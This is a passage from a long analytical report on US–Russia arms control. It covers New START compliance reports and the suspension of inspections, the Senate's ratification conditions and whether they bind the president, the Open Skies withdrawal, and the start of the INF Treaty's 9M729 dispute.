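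The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission, which handled disputes and questions about implementation, last met in October 2021, according to PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections*. In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause in inspections. On 8 August it notified Russia that it planned an inspection, and within about a day Russia had exempted all its facilities from inspection. Russia cited a clause on temporary exemptions and said that American visa and travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from reaching the United States.

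Schneider (2022) argued three weeks later in *Trust Without Verification* that Washington might have given Moscow a veto over the return of inspectors. An earlier US report had described the two countries as discussing "conditions for the safe resumption of inspections," which suggested that both had to be satisfied. Washington did try to end the pause by itself, so it had not conceded a legal veto, but Russia had one in practice because inspectors cannot enter a missile base without the host's cooperation.

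### The first report to accuse Russia

The commission was due to meet in Egypt in November 2022, but Russia called off the session four days beforehand and then refused to set another date. On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress it "cannot certify the Russian Federation to be in compliance," as the Arms Control Association reported.

The report found that Russia had violated the treaty by refusing inspections and by failing to hold the commission's session within the required 45 days. The department rejected Russia's use of the exemption clause to refuse inspections because the clause applied to specific conditions at specific facilities, none of which Russia had named. Either violation was enough to prevent certification, although neither added warheads to Russia's force.

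The department was also concerned about the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. In its last declaration, for 1 September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads on 540 missiles and bombers. That is an average of almost three each, so deploying one more typical missile would have put Russia over the limit. Without inspections, the department could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit throughout 2022, according to The Washington Times (2023). It thought Russia was probably under the limit at the end of the year, and that any excess earlier in 2022 had not been militarily significant.

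This uncertainty involved a handful of warheads, far fewer than the "many hundreds" that William Perry had in mind in 1995. Under the strict compliance standard, however, even one warhead over the limit of 1,550 would have been a violation, and the United States could not rule that out.

### Russia's suspension and the American countermeasures

President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty but not withdrawing. He wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine and to bring France and Britain into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. The Foreign Ministry argued that the United States was trying to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia and was in material breach of the treaty, meaning a violation serious enough to justify suspension. Russia promised to keep to the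 treaty's limits and to continue giving notice of missile launches.

The ministry's complaint about American weapons predated the war. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2023) had said on 8 February that the United States had wrongly removed more than 100 missile launchers and bombers from the count by converting or renaming them. Condition 10 gave the State Department no reason to address this complaint, because part B covers Russian compliance and the list of doubtful methods in part C covers only those that Russia has demonstrated. The department answered the Russian charges in a separate statement, which denied any American breach.

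Russia formally notified the United States of the suspension on 28 February and stopped sending data and most notifications the same day. On 14 March the United States replied that the suspension was legally invalid and that Russia remained bound by the treaty. The State Department's later findings depend on this position, because each notification Russia failed to send was another violation only if the treaty still bound Russia.

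The United States responded with countermeasures, steps that would ordinarily break a treaty but that international law permits after another party's breach, provided they are proportionate and reversible. It first withheld the data update due to Russia in March. In May it published its main totals anyway, including 1,419 deployed warheads, 131 below the limit.

On 1 June, according to Meduza's *U.S. announces countermeasures in response to Russia's violation of New START* (2023), the United States also stopped telling Russia the status and location of its missiles and launchers, withheld telemetry, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and withdrew standing clearance for their aircraft. The Biden administration said this would prevent Russia from benefiting from a treaty it refused to follow. By then neither country was carrying out the main verification measures, although the United States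 still considered the treaty in force.

After this, the annual reports could give the committees little information about reductions. The report published in January 2025 states that the United States eliminated six Minuteman III missiles and eight first stages of Trident II missiles in 2024. It gives no totals or reductions for Russia because Russia had not supplied the data. Part A requires details about each side, which the president cannot fully provide if the other country withholds the information.

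### What the reports found about the warhead limit

According to Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*, a State Department report describing the situation on 1 July 2023 found no significant Russian activity above the limits but warned that the department's confidence would diminish if Russia kept refusing verification. The report also noted that Russia now regarded the limits as a political rather than a legal commitment.

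In the annual report released in January 2024, the United States judged that Russia had probably stayed within the warhead limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *United States Issues Report on Russian Compliance with New START*. The next report was less reassuring.

| Year covered | Published | Russian compliance | Deployed warhead limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 January 2023 | "cannot certify"; two violations | unable to determine; probably under the limit at the end of the year |
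| 2023 | 31 January 2024 | violations, including refusal of inspections | "likely did not exceed" it |
| 2024 | January 2025 | "cannot certify"; five violations | unable to determine; may have exceeded it slightly at times |

The five violations in 2024 were refusing inspections, refusing to hold meetings of the commission, withholding notifications, withholding the twice-yearly data updates, and refusing to discuss telemetry exchanges. The department did not list exceeding the warhead limit as a violation. It assessed "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the 1,550-warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it "by a small number" for part of the year. It called this a serious compliance concern and put further details in a classified annex.

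Such an excess could have been unintentional. When a submarine goes in for long maintenance and unloads its missiles, the warheads on them stop counting toward the limit until the submarine is rearmed. A country close to the limit could exceed it because of a change in the maintenance schedule.

The U.S. State Department explained how each of the missing measures had helped it count Russia's deployed warheads. In the data updates, Russia declared how many warheads it had deployed in total and at each base, which gave analysts a starting point. They then learned from notifications when missiles entered or left service. At each base inspection, Russia had to declare how many warheads every missile there carried, and the chance of a spot check discouraged false declarations. National technical means could not supply this information on their own.

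The department acknowledged that restoring the measures would still have left some uncertainty about Russia's precise number. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it intended to observe the limits, but it refused to discuss the American concerns or offer information that might have eased them.

The answer to part D's question about telemetry was also short. The treaty provided for exchanges of data on up to five launches a year, with each side sharing data on the same number. The two sides had to agree on that number in the commission, but it did not meet, so they exchanged no data. The public report does not discuss whether Russia encrypted the telemetry from its tests, although that is a separate question in part D.

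Under part E, the department found no strategic imbalance that endangered the United States. It also declined to determine that Russia's violations threatened US national security. It attributed the national security test to condition 10, but the wording comes from condition 1.

### What a president could still certify under condition 2

Condition 2 gave the president no alternative to certifying each year that national technical means were sufficient "in conjunction with the verification activities provided for" in the treaty. After February 2023, however, the United States had neither inspections nor data exchanges.

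The one remaining argument for certifying was that condition 2 refers to the activities "provided for," not to activities that took place. In the American view, the treaty remained in force and still provided for inspections, so a lawyer could argue that satellites and the inspections described in the treaty would together be sufficient. But the president could then make the same certification every year even if Russia admitted no inspectors, which would make the yearly renewal pointless.

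He could also claim that national technical means alone were sufficient. Paul Nitze's definition of effective verification gives this claim some support. The State Department was highly confident that it would have noticed large-scale activity above the limits, and an excess of a few warheads would not have been militarily significant. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) judged that each side could probably count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence, but expected confidence about warheads to decline over time.

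Condition 2 requires effective monitoring of compliance with the treaty's provisions, and the warhead limit was one of the most important. By January 2025, the department could not determine whether Russia had observed that limit during the previous year. A president who still certified that monitoring was effective would have had to explain that "effective" monitoring could leave compliance with this limit undetermined.

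The certification also covers timely warning of a breakout. A breakout large enough to matter would probably involve a lot of activity at Russian bases, which American satellites would have a good chance of seeing. But Russia has reserve warheads that it could load onto missiles already in service, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Loading them would not change the number of missiles, which is what satellites count best.

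The Senate had also made it awkward for a president to admit he could not certify. Condition 2 includes the Senate's opinion that being unable to monitor Russian compliance would threaten US national security. This opinion does not bind the president, but if he had declined to certify, senators could have quoted it against the State Department, which was telling them that Russia's violations posed no such threat.

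The published condition 10 reports leave unclear what presidents did after Russia's suspension. The January 2025 report does not mention a certification under condition 2. President Biden may still have made one, since condition 2 does not require him to publish it and allows the accompanying monitoring report to be classified. The department has publicly admitted that national technical means could not replace the missing treaty measures.

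### How members of Congress used the findings

Members of Congress could ask about the reports in private briefings and cite them in public, according to *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. In January 2023, leaders of the Senate's national security committees responded to the first finding of noncompliance by warning that Russia's compliance with New START would be critical when the Senate considered any future arms treaty, Sawt Beirut reported.

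Others used the findings against the treaty. Three weeks before it expired, Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio accusing Russia of repeated and blatant violations (Mast, 2026). But he also called for renewed diplomacy on newer kinds of weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank critical of arms control, cited the January 2025 report to argue that New START was a "failed arms control agreement."

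The dates support only part of this criticism. For more than eleven years the United States made no accusation, and both countries reduced their forces on schedule. The refusals began in August 2022, less than six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. None of the three reports that followed concluded that Russia had exceeded the warhead limit, and the most worrying one said Russia may have exceeded it by a few warheads. If the treaty's purpose was to limit deployed weapons, the reports do not show that it failed.

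New START was also meant to let each side check the other's numbers, and critics have a better case on this point. The five Republicans who dissented in 2010 thought ten base inspections a year were too few. Inspections stopped in 2020, and the United States had no way to make Russia resume them. The treaty's verification measures were therefore unavailable when the two governments were most hostile and the information would have been most useful.

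The Congressional Research Service describes some members of Congress as seeing "continued value" in arms control and urging the United States and Russia to keep to the limits while they negotiated a new treaty. Supporters of arms control could also argue that verification worked because the United States caught Russia breaking the rules, but members seem to have relied less on that argument.

The reports were probably right to avoid the stronger claim that verification caught Russia's violations. Russia told the United States that it was closing its bases and cancelling the meeting, and it announced the suspension on television, so no inspector was needed to discover any of this. The two misplaced SS-12 missiles under the INF Treaty were better evidence that verification can catch a violation. Under New START, the finding that most depended on verification was the warhead count, and the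 State Department could not complete it once verification had stopped. The reports are therefore better evidence of the value of inspections and data exchanges than of their success in catching violations.

Critics could also argue that the reports damaged the treaty by provoking Russia. The January 2023 report came three weeks before Putin's announcement and may have contributed to it, but the report described refusals that Russia had made the previous August and November. The day before the report came out, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov also said that New START "may well fall victim" to American support for Ukraine, according to the Washington Examiner's *Russia blocks US arms control inspectors in blow to milestone treaty*.

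Russia first responded to the report by rejecting it and reaffirming an "unwavering commitment" to the treaty, which makes it less likely that the report persuaded Moscow to suspend. The Senate had set the 31 January deadline twelve years earlier, so the State Department did not choose the timing. A president could have waited for a calmer month only by sending the report late.

### After the treaty expired

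New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its terms did not allow another extension, and the two governments had not negotiated a successor. One more annual report, covering 2025, had been due on 31 January. It is unclear whether the State Department submitted it. On 26 February the Congressional Research Service was still citing the report on 2024 as its example of the department's annual findings. The department could have sent the committees a later report without publishing it, although it had published the earlier ones.

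The yearly reports and certifications ended with the treaty, according to NTI. But Condition 10 sets no end point for the reports, unlike the condition on tactical nuclear weapons. A senator could therefore argue that the president still owes a report in January 2027 on the 36 days of 2026 when the treaty was in force.

No binding agreement replaced the treaty. In September 2025 Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not accept. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called it a "bad deal" that was being "grossly violated" and said he wanted a new and better one, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). His under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, gave reasons mostly unrelated to the compliance reports. He said a treaty with Russia alone was no longer appropriate because China was building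 up its arsenal without limits and New START did not cover Russia's tactical weapons.

The Kremlin said that American and Russian negotiators discussed the subject in Abu Dhabi that week and agreed that talks should start quickly. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, dismissed the idea of an informal extension, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). On 11 February Russian officials said Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, later said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to respect them, according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official*.

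Talks on a replacement had still not begun by late September, when Peskov said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control negotiations. Putin said afterward that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

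A declaration of this kind has no resolution of ratification, so the Senate cannot attach a reporting condition to one. The New START resolution states that further arms reduction agreements may be made only as treaties, but the Congressional Research Service notes that presidents can also make nonbinding political commitments, which may not need the Senate's approval. If Trump and Putin had agreed informally to stay below 1,550 warheads, the United States would have had the same difficulty checking Russia's numbers, and condition 10 would not have required anyone to report it.

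NTI suggests that Congress use the annual defense authorization law to require new reports tied to any decision to raise US forces above the former New START limits. The administration would have to assess how Russia, China and US allies were likely to respond, estimate what the increase would cost, and explain how it planned to restrain Russian and Chinese forces. Congress could require these reports without a treaty, but they would rely on what US intelligence could learn without Russian data or access to Russian bases.

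## What the president must do after a violation, and whether the conditions bind

A president could satisfy New START's condition 10 by describing Russia's violations to two Senate committees every January. Condition 1 required more only if he determined that Russia was violating the treaty, or acting against its object and purpose, "so as to threaten the national security interests of the United States." He then had to consult the Senate, seek an urgent meeting with Russia "at the highest diplomatic level" and promptly send senators a report.

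The president had to state in the report whether staying in the treaty still served US security, and how the United States would make up for the harm. If he decided to stay after finding a threat to national security, he would have had to defend that decision in writing. But condition 1, as printed in the Congressional Record, set no deadline in days for the meeting or the report. It also required the president only to seek a meeting, so a Russian refusal would not have put him in breach.

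Condition 4 concerns Russia's intentions, so it could apply before Russia had exceeded any limit. The president had to tell the two committees about a planned breakout so that the government could decide whether the danger to the country's "supreme interests" might justify withdrawal. The condition gives the committees no vote on whether to withdraw, and the Senate's clauses on violations of START II, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe do not mention withdrawal.

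### How the clauses changed between 1996 and 2010

Most of condition 1 dates from the START II resolution of January 1996, printed in the Congressional Record (1996). The START II version also covered violations of START I, whose parties included Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. If one of those three violated START I, the president had to ask Russia whether the two treaties could continue, and submit any change in American obligations to the Senate.

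If the noncompliance persisted, the president had to "seek a Senate resolution of support of continued adherence" to one or both treaties. According to a 1995 floor summary published by GovInfo, the condition would show that the Senate regarded such conduct as "a most serious matter."

The START II resolution also included declaration 8, which was broader but nonbinding. The Senate expected the president to submit a written report within 30 days of any finding that Russia was not complying, whether or not the violation threatened US security, and to explain why the United States should remain a party. START II never took effect, so no president had to act on either provision.

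For the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Senate added to the president's duties. Under condition 13, in the text published by the U.S. Senate, the president must urgently seek a challenge inspection of the suspected country and carry out any sanctions US law already requires. If "noncompliance has been determined," he must also ask the UN Security Council to impose sanctions. If the noncompliance lasts more than a year after his determination, he must consult the Senate "for the purposes of obtaining a resolution of support for continued adherence."

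The one-year limit made condition 13 stricter than its START II predecessor, which let the president decide when noncompliance had persisted long enough. But the president's duty became weaker, because he could claim to have met condition 13 by consulting senators and then letting the matter drop, whereas the START II clause required him to seek the resolution.

The Senate used nearly the same text three weeks later, in May 1997, when it approved changes to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. That treaty limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. Russia had threatened to break the limits on its flanks, the northern and southern edges of the treaty area, and the parties agreed to revise them. The majority leader, Trent Lott, said in the Congressional Record (1997) that the precedent of changing a treaty "to accommodate violations by a major signatory" worried many senators.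 The Senate still approved the flank agreement by 100 to 0.

New START's condition 1 has neither the one-year limit nor the resolution of support, so it did not require the president to ask the Senate to vote on the treaty again.

| Resolution | What the president must determine | What he must then do | If the violation continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| START II (1996) | A party is acting against the purpose of START I or START II, or is violating either so as to threaten US security | Consult and report; seek a high-level meeting | Seek a resolution of support; no deadline |
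| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Persuasive information exists that a member keeps a production capability, is developing new agents, or is otherwise violating the convention so as to threaten US security | Consult and report; seek a challenge inspection, a high-level meeting and sanctions | After one year, consult the Senate to obtain a resolution of support |
| Flank agreement (1997) | Persuasive information exists of a violation that threatens US security | Consult and report; seek an inspection, a high-level meeting and sanctions | After one year, consult the Senate to obtain a resolution of support |
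| New START (2010) | Russia is violating the treaty or acting against its purpose so as to threaten US security | Consult; seek a high-level meeting; report on whether to stay and how to redress the harm | No further duty |

### The president's own determination

All four clauses begin with the words "If the President determines," so no senator, intelligence agency or international inspector can start the process, however certain they are that another country is cheating. In most cases the president must judge both whether there is a violation and what threat it poses.

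In January 2025 the State Department reported five Russian violations of New START but declined to determine that they threatened US national security. Condition 1 therefore required nothing of the president for violations in 2024, even though Russia had suspended its participation and admitted no inspectors. The department's judgement was consistent with its finding that the strategic balance was intact. But determining that the violations did threaten national security would have obliged President Biden to seek an urgent top-level meeting with Moscow during the war in Ukraine, which may have made that determination unattractive.

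The Senate knew of a similar problem when it wrote the flank agreement's clause. Elsewhere in the same resolution, printed in the Congressional Record, it said that Russia and other parties were already violating the treaty. But senators still had to wait for the president to determine that a violation threatened US security.

The Senate treated Armenia differently. The president had until 1 August 1997, eleven weeks after the vote, to report whether Armenia had complied with the treaty when it let weapons pass through its territory to secessionists in Azerbaijan. If it had not, he had to explain what he had done to carry out the sanctions US law required. A president can decline to make a determination, but a report on a named country with a fixed deadline is harder to avoid.

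Leaving the determination to the president has advantages. He has the fullest access to intelligence and has to deal with the other government afterward. If a committee could start the process, a few opponents of a treaty might use a minor lapse to force a diplomatic crisis. The drawback is that the president is often the one who most wants to preserve the treaty.

None of the clauses ends a treaty. If the Senate rejected a resolution of support, condition 13 would not require the president to withdraw from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The resolution might also fail even with majority support, because 41 senators can normally block a vote on a measure. The president would be politically weaker, but US obligations under the treaty would not change.

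The Senate could not easily end the treaty on its own either. The Congressional Research Service found in 2001 that the United States had ended treaties in so many ways that no settled procedure existed. Congress can pass a law that overrides a treaty inside the United States, but that does not release the country from its obligations to other governments.

### Condition 13, Syria and Russia

The State Department's findings against Syria and Russia might seem enough to trigger condition 13, because two of its grounds, keeping a production capability and developing new chemical agents, do not require a separate finding that the conduct threatens the United States. The department has accused Russia of using Novichok nerve agents and of never declaring its whole stockpile.

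But the department can certify a country in noncompliance under condition 10 every year without the president ever making a determination under condition 13. The published reports do not show whether a president has made one. A determination would have obliged the president to seek a challenge inspection. The reports of 2011, 2022 and 2024 mention no American request for one, but each also has a classified version.

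Condition 13 also has an exception that could keep a determination out of public view. If a required step would endanger intelligence sources, the president can instead send a detailed explanation to the chairmen of the two intelligence committees within 15 days. The exception could apply to many serious cases, because demanding an inspection can reveal how the United States learned about a site.

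If President Trump had made the determination in April 2018, when the department certified Russia and Syria in noncompliance, the one-year period would have ended in April 2019. He would then have had to consult the Senate about a resolution supporting continued membership. Senators would have had good reason to agree, because by leaving, the United States would have lost its vote in the OPCW without stopping either country's violations.

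Some of the other steps suit certain violators better than others. Russia can veto sanctions in the Security Council, so asking for sanctions against Russia would produce little more than a public debate. In Syria's case, the United States worked with other OPCW members in 2021 to suspend the country's voting rights in the organization, a measure that Condition 13 does not mention.

### The Australia Group and a change of circumstances

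Condition 7 requires the president to certify every year that Australia Group members control exports of chemical and biological materials at least as effectively as they did when the United States ratified the convention. He must also certify that the group remains "a viable mechanism" for limiting the spread of these materials. Other conditions usually require action only after the president finds that something has gone wrong.

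If the president cannot certify this, he must consult the Senate to obtain a resolution of support for remaining in the convention. This requirement applies without a one-year delay, even if no country has violated the convention. For example, Australia Group members could relax their export controls without breaking any chemical weapons obligation, and the president would still have to consult the Senate.

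The Senate declared that the group's collapse, or a substantial weakening of its controls, would be "a fundamental change in circumstances affecting the object and purpose of the Convention." The phrase comes from the law of treaties, under which a country may, in narrow cases, leave a treaty because the circumstances on which its consent depended have changed radically and unexpectedly. The Senate thus prepared a legal argument for withdrawal in advance.

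Other members would probably have rejected the argument. Most of them did not belong to the Australia Group and had never promised to maintain its controls, and a declaration by the US Senate does not bind them. The United States could also hardly have called the group's collapse unforeseen, since it had written down in advance what it would do if that happened.

The annual certification could also fail well before the group collapsed. If a few members dropped controls on some equipment, the president might no longer be able to certify that controls were "equally effective," even if they had not been substantially weakened. Yet the consultation clause is worded as if a fundamental change has occurred whenever he cannot certify.

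In the meantime, Condition 7 requires the president to consult the two foreign affairs committees about the Australia Group at least twice a year. He must also block any member's attempt to persuade the group that the convention requires it to remove controls on chemical weapons materials. The group works informally, so the United States can usually influence it more easily than it can influence a suspected violator.

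### Money compared with consultation

Condition 3 withheld half of the US contribution to the OPCW until the president certified that the organization had an independent oversight office. The office had to audit how the OPCW stored confidential information, have access to all of the organization's records and protect employees who complained.

The 240 days for certifying ran out in December 1997, but the United States would pay in full until 29 April 1998, so the OPCW could not lose any money until about four months after the deadline. Condition 22 capped the US contribution at $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation, so losing half of it would at first have meant losing no more than $12.5 million.

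This arrangement has a practical advantage over the noncompliance clauses because the president does not have to accuse anyone. If he does nothing, the money stays in the Treasury, whereas under condition 13 a president who does nothing has no further duties. Officials can tell whether he has signed a certification, and the OPCW knows what it must do to be paid.

But withholding money only puts pressure on those who depend on it. The OPCW relies on its members' contributions, while Russia and Syria would have lost nothing if the United States had paid less. They might even have benefited, because the OPCW would have had less to spend on inspections. Sanctions can cost a violator money, but condition 13 obliges the president to impose only those that other laws already require.

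Withholding can also harm the country that does it, because the convention restricts the vote of a member that falls too far behind in its payments, unless the cause is beyond that member's control. In condition 20 the Senate argued that a refusal by Congress to pay is beyond the executive branch's control, so the United States should keep its vote. But the OPCW decides whether to accept that argument.

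Consultation is less burdensome and can address any violation, including one by a country that does not care about American contributions. It also lets senators question the president before he has settled on a response, but he can still disregard their views.

Congress could in theory penalize a president who ignored a condition by withholding funds, for example by cutting an office's budget until a late report arrived. The Senate can write a condition on its own, but withholding funds would require a law, which the House would also have to pass and the president could veto.

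### Reagan's objection to the INF condition

The Senate describes its conditions as "binding upon the President," but presidents have not always agreed about what that means. The clearest dispute concerned the INF condition on treaty interpretation, which the Senate adopted 72 to 27 on 26 May 1988, the day before it approved the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Clears Last Big Hurdle on INF Treaty*, the condition required the United States to interpret the treaty by the understanding the president and the Senate shared at the time of ratification, and to settle later disputes under US law.

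Robert Byrd had offered it as a compromise to replace a stronger committee version, which referred directly to a constitutional mandate for the Senate's role in interpretation. Twenty Republicans supported Byrd, including the minority leader, Robert Dole, though Dole said the administration had not endorsed the text. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, warned of a "doctrine of two treaties," in which presidents would negotiate one agreement with a foreign power and another with the Senate.

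Pete Wilson of California then proposed that no interpretation should bind the United States unless it equally bound the Soviet Union. Byrd believed this would nullify his condition, and the Senate tabled the proposal by only 53 to 45. At least 17 senators who had supported Byrd's condition voted against tabling Wilson's proposal, so Specter's concern was more widespread than the 72 to 27 vote on Byrd's condition suggests.

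Reagan raised the same problem in his letter to the Senate two weeks later, published by the Reagan Library (1988). He argued that a treaty could have one meaning in international law and another in American law, leaving the United States under restrictions that the Soviet Union did not share. He also objected that the committee's report placed executive branch statements to the Senate above the negotiating record, the intentions of the parties and their later conduct.

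Reagan conceded that a president must respect understandings reached with the Senate, provided the executive branch had communicated them authoritatively and the Senate had relied on them in giving its consent. He also promised not to change the interpretation of the INF Treaty that his officials had presented. But he wrote that he could not accept that a condition "can alter the allocation of rights and duties under the Constitution."

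By then Reagan had already ratified the treaty, and with it the Senate's conditions. This favors the Senate's position, because he disputed a condition of its consent only after acting on that consent. However, he had stated his objection on the day of the Senate's vote, before he exchanged the instruments of ratification.

But according to the Congressional Research Service, a condition must be consistent with the Constitution, and the Senate cannot use one to exercise a power that belongs exclusively to another branch. If the president alone had the power to interpret treaties, Reagan could not have given part of that power to the Senate by ratifying the INF Treaty. The dispute therefore depends more on who has the power to interpret treaties than on whether Reagan accepted the condition.

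Reagan's objection is weaker against a duty to report. A president who tells the Senate that Russia has refused an inspection does not give the treaty a second meaning or surrender control of diplomacy. Most of the compliance conditions impose such duties, which may be one reason presidents have usually accepted them.

The Senate continued to defend the INF condition, reaffirming in its resolutions on START II, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the flank agreement that the same principles applied to all treaties. In the flank agreement resolution, it also had to correct an interpretation that the condition's sponsors had not expected.

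The INF condition was meant to restrain the president, but in a November 1996 memorandum the Justice Department argued that it supported letting the president change treaty obligations either with the Senate's consent or by an ordinary statute, which would not require a two-thirds Senate vote. The department reasoned that the Senate had given shared understandings the same force as treaty text. Joe Biden, who had proposed the condition with Byrd, told the Senate that neither of them had ever thought a majority in both houses would be enough to amend a treaty. In Condition 8 of the flank resolution, the Senate explicitly rejected the department's reading.

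The debate on the flank agreement also gives conflicting evidence of how seriously the Clinton administration took binding language. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright offered senators a letter if they would replace the certification about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with a nonbinding statement. The offer would have made little sense if the administration saw no difference between the two. But the Senate's Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, said the administration wanted senators to approve the agreement and "let them work out what to do about this provision later."

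### The prospects of a court case

The Supreme Court has recognized that the Senate can attach conditions to its consent, and lower courts have generally applied them. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal courts apply the Senate's understanding of "torture" in the Convention against Torture, even when other countries define it differently. In such cases a court must decide what the law means for a particular person.

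A late compliance report does not deprive anyone of a right that a court would normally protect. A senator who sued over one would have to show a personal injury or persuade the judge that the Senate's injury was his own. A company facing a chemical weapons inspection would have a much better case if the government ignored the warrant requirement in condition 28, because the search would be an injury to the company itself.

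Courts have also declined to decide disputes between the president and members of Congress over foreign agreements. In 1977 Senator Dole sued to stop President Carter from returning Hungary's coronation regalia, arguing that the transfer needed the Senate's consent. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court of appeals held that this was a political question for the other branches.

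Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress also failed when they sued President Carter for ending the defense treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate. In 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the lower courts to dismiss the case, *Goldwater v. Carter*. Four justices considered it a political question. Justice Lewis Powell disagreed but thought the case premature, because Congress as a body had not confronted the president.

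Powell's reasoning might allow a court to hear the case if the president openly refused to follow a condition and the Senate voted to challenge him, because the court could no longer say that only a few dissatisfied members had complained. Reagan accepted that the Supreme Court might ultimately rule on the INF condition. But a majority of senators would have to support the challenge, and the president's party would have reason to oppose it. The Senate would also be using a simple majority to defend a condition it had adopted in a resolution that needed two-thirds.

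### The Open Skies notice period

Congress has also used a law passed by both houses, rather than a Senate condition, to set requirements for withdrawing from a treaty. The Treaty on Open Skies allows its members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The annual defense authorization act, which President Trump signed in December 2019, required the secretaries of state and defense to notify Congress at least 120 days before the United States gave the other members notice of withdrawal.

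His administration notified the other members on 22 May 2020 without waiting the 120 days, and the United States left on 22 November. If the administration had told Congress on 22 May and then waited, it could not have notified the other members until 19 September. The treaty's six-month notice period would then have lasted until March 2021, after Joe Biden became president, and he could have canceled the withdrawal.

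The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel defended the decision that September. It concluded that the law delaying withdrawal by 120 days unconstitutionally interfered with the president's exclusive authority to carry out treaties and conduct diplomacy. In its view, that authority includes using a treaty's withdrawal clause.

The Democratic chairmen of the House Foreign Affairs and Armed Services committees, Eliot Engel and Adam Smith, said the administration had broken the law. Critics could argue that Congress had required only advance notice and had let the president decide whether to withdraw. They could also cite Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the 1952 steel seizure case, which said that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, and that a court can then side with him only if the Constitution leaves Congress no power over the matter. The Constitution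 does not mention withdrawal from treaties, and past practice is mixed, so the department's claim of exclusive authority went further than the text or history clearly supports.

The Open Skies decision would help a president who wanted to ignore a Senate condition delaying withdrawal. If Congress cannot impose a 120-day wait by statute, the Office of Legal Counsel would be unlikely to conclude that the Senate can impose one alone. A senator could answer that a condition is part of the terms on which the president received consent, while Congress added the Open Skies requirement long after the United States had joined. That argument has some force, but the senator would still need to find a court willing to hear it.

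The Justice Department's reasoning applies less easily to the reporting conditions, because a president who sends the Senate an annual compliance report, or explains why a treaty still serves US interests, remains free to stay in the treaty or leave it whenever he chooses.

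## From a finding of violation to withdrawal from the INF Treaty

The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019, after five years of accusing Russia of violating it with a new cruise missile. The State Department made the accusation in the compliance report that Congress requires by statute. The Senate's 1988 resolution played no direct part because it did not require yearly compliance reports.

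### How the statutory report works

According to Ford's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020), the first US compliance report appeared in 1984, and the early reports dealt only with the Soviet Union. In 1985 Congress passed laws requiring such reports, including an amendment to the Arms Control and Disarmament Act. Congress rewrote the requirement in 1994, and the reports began to cover other countries.

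The current reporting requirement is in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. The president must submit the report by 15 April each year. The secretary of state prepares it with the concurrence of the director of national intelligence, and it covers American compliance, other countries' compliance and any arms control negotiations. The president must describe any question about another country's compliance, assess any damage to US security and recommend a response. The report must include each significant question every year until the president reports that it has been resolved.

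A report required by a resolution of ratification usually concerns one treaty, and the Senate alone writes its terms. The statutory report covers all arms control agreements, and Congress can change its requirements by passing another law, as it has done five times since 1994. Until the end of 2013, the report went only to the speaker of the House and the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Six committees now receive it, including those on armed services and intelligence.

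Another change, made in 2015, requires the director of national intelligence to send Congress a separate assessment of other countries' compliance by 15 June if the president misses the April deadline. The Senate's condition on chemical weapons has no such requirement.

A finding of violation in the statutory report also requires the Treasury to identify, within 30 days, people and companies from the offending country that contributed to the violation. Federal agencies generally may not sign contracts with them.

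In the 2014 edition of the statutory report, the U.S. State Department referred readers to the separate New START report required by condition 10 and attached a copy. There was no separate report on the INF Treaty, so the department used the statutory report to present its finding that Russia had violated that treaty.

### A missile tested in two ways

The INF Treaty banned only ground-launched missiles, with ranges starting at 500 kilometers. Both countries could keep missiles with the same ranges on ships and aircraft. They could also test a naval missile on land if they used a fixed launcher built only for tests.

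In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF)*, Coats explained in November 2018 how he believed Russia had exploited this rule. Russia first fired the missile, the 9M729, from a fixed launcher to a distance well over 500 kilometers. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to a distance under 500 kilometers.

Each kind of test could look legal by itself. The long flights could have been tests of a naval missile, and the short ones tests of a permitted ground-launched missile. To find a violation, American analysts had to establish that Russia was using one missile for both. They had to do this without the treaty's inspections, which had ended in May 2001.

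Russia probably began developing the missile by the mid-2000s and started testing it in 2008 at Kapustin Yar, in western Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia had completed the flight tests by 2015.

### What senators knew before the New START vote

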